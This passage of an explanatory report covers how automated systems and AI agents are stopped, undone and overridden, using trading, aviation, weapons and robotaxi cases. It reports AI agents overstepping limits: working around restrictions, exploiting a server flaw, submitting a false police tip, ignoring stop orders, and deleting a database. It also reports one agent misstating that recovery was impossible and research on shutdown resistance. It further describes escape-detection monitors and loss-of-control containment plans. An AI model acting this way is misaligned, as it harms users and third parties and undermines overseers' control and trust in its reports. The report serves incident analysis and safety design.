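One answer is that the operator was there to judge whose turn it was to cross the bridge. Following a single lane to its end is much easier, and the stopping system might manage it. The operator could help by entering only when the bridge is empty and there is space to stop on the far side. But a lorry could still start across from the other end after the link fails. The car would then have to stop and perhaps reverse off the bridge. If it can't do so alone, a strict reading of the proposal rules out driving it across the bridge remotely. The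 car would instead wait before the bridge for someone to come and drive it, probably in a place where other traffic can get past.

Brettin and colleagues leave open whether operators might break the rule in an emergency, such as a natural disaster. If a wildfire were approaching the waiting car, and the car's link failed on average once an hour, the chance of losing the link during a 13-second crossing would be about 0.4%, so the operator should cross.

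## How is a software agent stopped and its actions undone?

An operator can usually stop a program at any point by ending its process, whereas a car that loses its link needs a safe place to stop. Undoing what the program did is a separate job, and it can fail even when the program has been stopped. The firm still owns the shares the program bought, the files it deleted are still missing, and people may already have read the messages it sent.

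This matters most for *AI agents*, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through *tools*, such as functions that send email or edit a database. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that change course mid-task, distinguishes an agent's stored information from the changes it has made in the world. A developer can reset the stored information, but only some actions in the world can be undone.

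### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In a costly example from before AI agents, an automated system at the US brokerage Knight Capital made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes what happened.

Knight's order router took customers' "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

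In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

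From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

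Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

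Removing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software faults, but it restores the previous version, which in Knight's case contained the fault. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the wrong diagnosis would have delayed the repair but caused no further trades.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

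### Trading kill switches

A trading *kill switch* blocks a firm's new orders and usually cancels existing orders that haven't yet traded. It can't reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how early it acts. A person or a preset limit can trigger it.

If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit on the account holding them in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, although it had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Even a $100 million limit, if connected, would have ended the trading after about 40 seconds.

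The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule focuses more on what the controls must prevent than on whether a person can shut the system off. But the SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists such a control among the SEC order's lessons for other brokers. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

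Knight had checked its compliance before the rule took effect. Staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

An automatic limit can also do harm. If it stops trading halfway through a pair of trades that should offset each other, the firm is left with only one of them and may lose money on it. But the firm can estimate that loss in advance, which is much harder to do for a faulty agent that keeps trading until somebody finds the fault.

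### Noticing that something is wrong

A single wrong action by an AI agent may be harder to notice than Knight's huge position, which staff could see on their screens, because it may look like ordinary use of a website. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

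In an automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

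Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and then ended the testing process responsible. It told the police on October 7. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, which prevented harm by keeping it from investigators.

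Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviors in the report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In one case, Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a live website although it was instructed to stop before submitting. In another, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script and used the flaw to run commands on the university's server.

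The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The company still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. In tests, its new detection and blocking tools stopped every case in the report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence about behavior nobody has seen yet.

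Long delays in detection are common. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 went unnoticed for 22 and 10 days, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In an earlier set of cases, Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic dates the first case to April 2026 but took roughly three months to notice the problem. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

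Anthropic has since tried to bring the two closer together. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the police tip, because that test deliberately gave the model access to websites.

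### Halting the process

People need to be able to stop a malfunctioning agent without its cooperation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

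The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent compresses the contents of its full working memory so that it can continue. The agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she wrote that, as another precaution, she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files.

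At 6:00 p.m., a Meta AI director asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capital letters, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

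Yue's messages could work only if the agent processed and acted on them. Killing the processes worked because the operating system carries out that command whatever the agent is doing. A button on her phone that sent the same command to the operating system might have saved her the run. Her original safeguard had a similar weakness because it existed only as text in the agent's memory. If she had instead denied the agent's account permission to delete anything, compaction couldn't have removed the restriction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that recent research suggests some AI models may also resist shutdown.

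Stopping an agent can leave a task half finished. If the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, a sudden stop may leave some records in both places or in neither. Stopping it is still usually better than letting a faulty agent continue, but whoever stops it has to check what it was doing at the time.

### Revoking credentials and isolating systems

Killing one process may not stop the agent if it has started other programs or scheduled work on another machine. The next step is to revoke its *credentials*, the passwords, keys and access tokens it uses to log in to other services. Those services then reject its requests, even from copies that nobody knew were running. The people repairing the damage need their own credentials, or revoking the agent's will lock them out too.

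People can revoke only the credentials they know an agent has. In Anthropic's October cases, some models used browser settings and access tokens to get information that a website normally charged for. Revoking only the credentials Anthropic had given the model might not have ended that access.

*Isolation* cuts the agent's machine off from the network, which also interrupts any legitimate work there. Operators don't have to find every credential first, but only if the machine is actually cut off. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment for some cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. In one case, a model published a software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems in that time. Taking the package down prevented new downloads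 but couldn't reverse what it had done on those machines.

### Restoring from a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state, and a *rollback* returns the system to that state. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

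Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he wrote that the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, rollbacks covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documents. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim from an agent in future. An agent that has just malfunctioned is a poor source of information about the damage, and someone who believed this one might have given up on data that still existed.

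Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one, so that an agent's mistake while building an app should affect only test data. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the project's files, settings, conversation with the agent and database contents, but a rollback doesn't change the database by default. The user can choose to include the development database, while the live one needs a separate restore. After a deletion like Lemkin's, a user who relied on the default could end up with working code and an empty database. Rollbacks leave the database out by default because restoring an old copy of a live database also erases every order and customer record added since.

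Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is restoring it already has the authority to write it back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's edits. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes unresolved. These were 48 small trials with made-up files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they can't be used to estimate how often recovery succeeds in practice.

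Slow detection makes an agent's actions harder to undo. If an agent corrupts a price list at 9:00 and staff make 40 correct changes before anyone notices at 11:00, restoring the copy from just before the error also erases those 40 changes. A person has to either restore the copy and redo the changes, or keep the current list and fix the agent's errors one by one.

Restoring an agent's memory can cause new mistakes. If an agent pays an invoice at 10:05 and an operator returns it to its 10:00 checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes such repeated actions, and also restores that revive an authorization that should no longer be valid. One research system, ACRFence, guards against both by recording irreversible effects and checking that record after a restore. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and its environment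 together, and keeps information from the failed attempts so that the agent can try something else. That helps if the checkpoint covers everything the agent changed, but it can't recover money already paid to another company.

### Compensating for what nobody can reverse

When restoration is impossible, people can try *compensation*, an action that offsets the earlier one. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a systematic version called a *saga*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into smaller transactions, each with an action that can undo its side effects. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to hire a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

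The cancellations may cost money, and the airline still has the traveller's name. Compensation therefore often leaves something behind:

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a private file | Restore a saved copy | Loss of a colleague's later edits |
| Paid the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back | Fees, delay or a refusal |
| Emailed a confidential document | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of it |
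| Published a harmful software package | Remove it and warn users | Damage on machines that ran it |

Compensation can also fail. Suppose an agent took five actions and each compensating action has an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that all five work is only about 77%, so somebody has to check the result.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is anything to compensate for. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. If an agent sends a payment to a supplier and the connection times out, the bank may or may not have processed it. A second attempt could pay the supplier twice, and a refund request could be for money the supplier never received. The agent or its operator should first look up the payment in the bank's records, if the bank allows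 this.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should make an agent's actions easier to undo by letting it label each request with the task it belongs to, so that a service can later revert everything from that task. Most services weren't built for this, because their designers expected human users, who make fewer requests and mostly get them right. Agents' own software often can't roll back either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest of the capabilities it examined. In most of the systems it covers, if an agent takes an irreversible action because of a stored record that later turns out to be corrupted or unauthorized, nobody can trace which of the agent's decisions need repair.

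### Limits and approvals before an action

If nobody can undo an action, people have to control it before it happens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email and would require explicit authorization for actions whose effects can't be offset afterward. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action and rejects the action if it isn't reversible enough.

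Waghmare and Sufi instead rate each tool in advance, using five classes based on how hard its actions are to undo. The lowest class is for tools that only read data. The highest includes tools that send content to outsiders, and the software also assigns it by default to tools it doesn't recognize. In their list of 536 tools, 62% only read data and 21% are in the highest class. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the list, and the review rated most of the others as harder to undo than the list did.

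They then applied the scheme to recordings of earlier agent runs, some of which included attacks intended to misuse the agent. The scheme would have required approval before all 29 harmful actions that they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It covered the other 11 because it treats a web visit as a possible leak if the agent has already read data.

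In 1,209 harmless runs, the scheme would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per run. Someone who oversees 100 runs a day would get about 157 requests, nearly all for harmless actions. Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies here, because a person who approves many harmless requests may stop reading them.

A limit takes much less of a person's attention. If Yue's agent had needed her approval to delete more than ten emails, it would have deleted at most ten before it had to wait for her. Limits suit actions whose harm adds up, such as deletions, payments and trades. They are less useful when a single action can do serious harm, such as sending a confidential document to the wrong person. A company could set limits on the first kind of action and require approval for every action of the second kind.

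### Plans for losing control altogether

Gruetzemacher considers much larger failures, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. He builds on earlier plans from the research organizations RAND, Apollo Research and CLTR.

His response has two steps before recovery. *Containment* stops the incident by cutting off what the AI systems need, such as data centers, networks or power. *Threat neutralization* then removes the cause. If people lift the containment before removing the cause, the incident starts again. Knight made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it tried to repair its router without first disconnecting it.

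The best way to contain an AI system depends on whether it is working against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. He expects such an accident to end once the connections between the systems are broken. An AI system that works against its operators could adapt to a fixed response, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. These range from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down power supplies.

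Cutting power to a region could also disable life support equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown, partly because officials are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable.

The framework deliberately does not cover how to detect an incident or verify that it is real. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work even if both go badly. This is plausible for a circuit breaker that acts on something measurable, such as the size of a trading position. It is less plausible for the escalating measures, because officials would have to agree that an AI system was out of control before they cut off a city's power. The signs might be much less clear than Knight's trading position, and even in that case Knight's staff were still searching for the cause while the orders continued.

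Any such plan must also specify who acts. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI systems more autonomy only if each safety property, including the ability to recover, has a measurable warning signal, a control action chosen in advance and a clearly assigned person to report problems to. Knight's screens showed the signal, but its router had no automatic stop and its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect it.

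## Should a person always be able to override the system?

Neither Knight Capital's router nor the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox requested human intervention, so people had to override them. The argument for always allowing an override is that designers can't foresee every failure, and a system may be unable to detect its own errors. Others can object that the person may also be wrong, and may have less information about the situation than the system does.

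### An override that pilots couldn't use in time

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be nearing a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

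The crew did have an override, a pair of cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. The night before, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft when the same fault appeared, and had flown on to their destination. But the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT (2019), found that the manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS. The earlier crew also hadn't logged that they had needed the switches.

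Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012, according to a US House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. MCAS could move the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who took 10 would have to correct the full 2.5. The NTSB (2019) reported that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a bad sensor sets off, which compete for the crew's attention.

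On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines to use the two switches. The crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer with the backup hand wheel. Shortly before the crash they used the electric trim switches again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, thought Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft, including its speed.

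Both crashes support the case for override, because the system acted wrongly and only the pilots could have recognized it. They also show that a switch is of little use to someone who can't identify the fault or can't fly the aircraft after using it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, it required changes to MCAS itself, which now compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

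### An override that nobody used

The Patriot air defense system can select and fire at targets automatically, or recommend targets for its crew to approve. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary says the Patriot identified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system.

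The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly concluded in 2005 that Patriot operators should have more involvement and control. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a flying object was far more likely to be friendly than the design assumed.

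Giving the operators more control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had a reason to doubt the label on their screen. They already had the authority to refuse, but their only evidence came from the system that had mislabeled the aircraft. An independent source of information, such as a better link to headquarters or a separate track of friendly aircraft, might have helped more than another way to override the system.

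### When the machine takes over from the person

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), then returns control.

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or become so absorbed in a target that they don't notice the ground. In a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student blacked out and his F-16 dived at high speed while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

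Most of those pilots would have died if the system had needed a person's consent to act. Yet the pilot can also cancel Auto GCAS with a switch on the control stick. The NASA and Air Force engineers who developed it gave first priority to doing no harm, second to staying out of the pilot's way, and third to preventing collisions. They therefore made it wait until the last moment when a recovery would still work, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

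Auto GCAS and MCAS both move an aircraft's nose without a pilot's command, so their records differ because of how each system works and what pilots know about it. Auto GCAS acts briefly and rarely, and pilots know about it and can cancel it with one finger. MCAS acted repeatedly on one bad reading, and its pilots at first hadn't heard of it. The number of Auto GCAS saves isn't enough to judge the cancel switch, because it leaves out the times a pilot was right to cancel and the times a pilot cancelled and crashed.

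### How an override can cause the accident

Switching off a driverless system does not by itself stop the vehicle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash of a test car from the company Pony.ai. A rounding error caused a diagnostic check to register a false mismatch between the car's position and its map, and the driving system shut down. Within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. No person ordered the shutdown, but a passenger's emergency switch that only cut off the driving software would have the same effect.

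People also misuse controls when they find them. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood would immobilize it, which gave anyone with a cone an override the designers hadn't intended. A passenger may grab the wheel in panic or knock a control by accident. Kröger and Brettin consider errors by trained remote operators "rather likely" because the situation after a stop is complicated, though less likely with experience. In Austin, a remote agent's one-word wrong answer turned a safe state into a dangerous one by sending a Waymo past a school bus.

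Even a good supervisor will do this fairly often if the system is rarely wrong. Suppose that a car makes the wrong decision in 1 out of 1,000 difficult situations (the numbers are invented). A person watching it catches 90% of its mistakes, but also overrules 1% of its correct decisions:

*correct overrides = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9*

*mistaken overrides = 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10*

About 11 of every 12 overrides would be mistakes. The override is still worth having if each correct use prevents more than 11 times as much harm as each mistaken use causes. That could easily be true of a command to stop on a quiet street, where a mistake delays the passenger by a few minutes. It is much less likely for grabbing the wheel at motorway speed, where a mistake can kill somebody. As systems get better, mistaken overrides make up a larger share of the total, so the case for letting people steer weakens faster than the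 case for letting them stop the car.

### Who can override a robotaxi

Passengers in a driverless taxi have very little power over it. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle. Waymo's riders can press a button that asks the car to pull over, but the car's software determines where it stops. For people who own an automated car, however, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the owner's manual to show that the vehicle's operator can easily reach the mechanism for switching the automation on and off.

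Police officers and firefighters can do more, but it takes time. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release control to the firefighters, who then move it themselves.

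An Austin police officer went through the last part of this sequence after a mass shooting on March 1, 2026. The Austin Chronicle reports that the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. and that about eight minutes later a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped in the middle of a street, blocking an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which a woman pleads with the car to go and a man suggests getting into it.

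The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. After about 30 more seconds, he could get into the driver's seat. He then needed nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo's staff, to disengage the automation and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had meanwhile taken another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

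Three minutes is fast compared with San Francisco's blackout, when dispatchers spent most of an hour on hold, but slow when a police officer is standing beside a car that has a steering wheel. Most of the delay came from a check in which someone at Waymo decides who gets the controls. Anybody can scan a QR code, so without that check the man in the video, or a thief, could have driven off in the car.

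Officials don't want first responders to have to move disabled driverless cars routinely. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, testified at a March 2026 hearing that responders were having to move the cars physically, according to Futurism. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, SFCTA reports. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies, but San Francisco's responders said at the hearing that they had struggled to move stalled cars, and Waymo planned to update its training, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

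Hand signals are the quickest method when they work, because they don't require a connection or a conversation. But The Texas Tribune reports that Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including some in which cars failed to follow police officers' directions. In July 2026, NHTSA publicly called on developers to act on a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

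### What California requires

Since July 1, 2026, California's vehicle code, as reproduced by FindLaw, has required every driverless car to have a two-way voice device that connects emergency responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The law doesn't require manufacturers to install an override system that lets someone on the spot move the car. If a car has one, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. Ambulance crews count as emergency officials who can call the remote operator, but the clause on access to the override lists only law enforcement and firefighters. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from both the voice device requirement and the override clause.

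Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 require companies to have plans that explain to responders how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to immobilize it, how to disconnect its power and how to move it. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must update these plans every year. Remote staff must be able to help responders use the override. Whenever someone has to retrieve an immobilized car, the company must report how long it was stopped and what people tried before driving it away, so the state should eventually have figures on how well these methods work.

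Cars without a steering wheel or pedals are a harder problem because a firefighter who gets in has no manual controls to use. A new law, SB 1246, will apply to commercial ones from July 1, 2028. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyzed a version that would have let manufacturers choose between a manual override system and a remote way to put the car in neutral. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote staff to be able to turn the car off and keep it still, move it as responders direct, or put it in neutral so that responders can move it themselves.

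All of these commands come from a distance, so they need a working link. In an outage like the one in Wuhan, responders might be unable to drive or push a car. On San Francisco's hills, a car in neutral with no brake pedal could roll away from the people pushing it. If remote staff can't get the car moved, the manufacturer must immediately send a technician or a tow truck.

The law also lets cities seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. That may persuade companies to hire enough technicians, but an ambulance crew can't wait 30 minutes. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require standardized emergency guides. These guides would help firefighters who deal with cars from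 several companies, each with its own way in, but the bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress.

### What European and military rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known general rule on stopping an AI system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which was part of the Patriot crew's problem.

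The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed a delay to December 2, 2027, for systems like those above, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply to military systems. It also doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but future versions of those rules must take it into account.

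US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (last reissued in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions before continuing. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

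The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so it doesn't guarantee that a person can override every weapon at every moment. Most weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. If a weapon loses its link and nobody can send it a command, the limits on time and area stop the attack in place of an override. They can't correct a mistake inside those limits, and both Patriot shootdowns happened in places where the operators expected to be defending themselves.

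### Anyone may stop it, few may drive it

A workable compromise for cars is to let almost anyone stop the car but very few people take over the driving. Stopping requires much less understanding of the road than driving does, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a steering mistake.

For an override to be safe, a command to stop has to start a minimal risk maneuver instead of cutting off the automation, which is what happened to the Pony.ai car. If a passenger presses the stop button on a motorway, the car should head for the shoulder or the next exit. Remote staff, who can see more of the situation, might also have a command that halts the car at once. Such a command could have shortened the dragging of the pedestrian in the Cruise crash.

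Restarting a car needs stricter control than stopping it, as the school bus case showed, and this would also limit the damage from pranks. If a passenger presses the stop button for fun, remote staff can check the cameras and restart the car within a minute or so, and the company knows who was riding. A cone on the hood is harder to deal with because someone has to come and remove it.

The compromise would have done little for the ambulance in Austin. The Waymo had already stopped in one of the worst possible places, so letting more people stop it would have changed nothing. Someone at the scene needed quick permission to drive it. The few people who can override the system therefore have to include those most likely to be at the scene, and their access shouldn't depend on a phone call. Lifts in many buildings have a key switch that puts firefighters in control, and a similar lock on a robotaxi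 would work without a network connection. Some keys would reach people who shouldn't have them, as lift keys do. A low speed limit whenever the key is in use would make a stolen one much less dangerous and still let someone clear a lane.

Aircraft and weapons need a different kind of override from cars, because they have no equivalent of parking at the curb. A pilot can switch off one function, such as MCAS, but must then fly without it, so designers have to make sure the aircraft remains controllable at any speed where the pilot might need to do so. A Patriot crew can hold fire, but if the target is a real missile, it could kill the people the battery is protecting. How easily one doubtful operator should be able to veto a launch depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky. With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, it should have been very easy.

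## How does making the system fully responsible change its design?

Requiring someone to step in affects a car's design more than just letting them do so with an override, because the maker can leave out any function that person will perform. If a driver has to respond to a failure, the maker must warn the driver and keep the car under control until the driver can act. If nobody in the car has that duty, the maker must provide equipment or employees to do everything the driver would have done.

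### Replacing what a driver would do

Suppose one of a car's two steering motors fails on a motorway. If a driver is on call, the maker has to ensure only that the car can stay in its lane for the time budget, perhaps 10 seconds, and then stop if the driver hasn't responded. The maker doesn't have to provide for the remaining tasks, because the driver chooses a place to stop, puts out a warning triangle, gets the children behind the barrier and phones a garage.

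In driverless cars, the second steering motor has to steer all the way to the stopping place, and someone has to run a control center and a recovery service for as long as the cars are on the road.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for approving the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Many of them replace something a driver would do after a failure:

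| What a driver would do | What the EU requires instead |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The system diagnoses its own faults and judges whether it can still drive |
| Find a place to stop | A minimal risk maneuver to the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s² |
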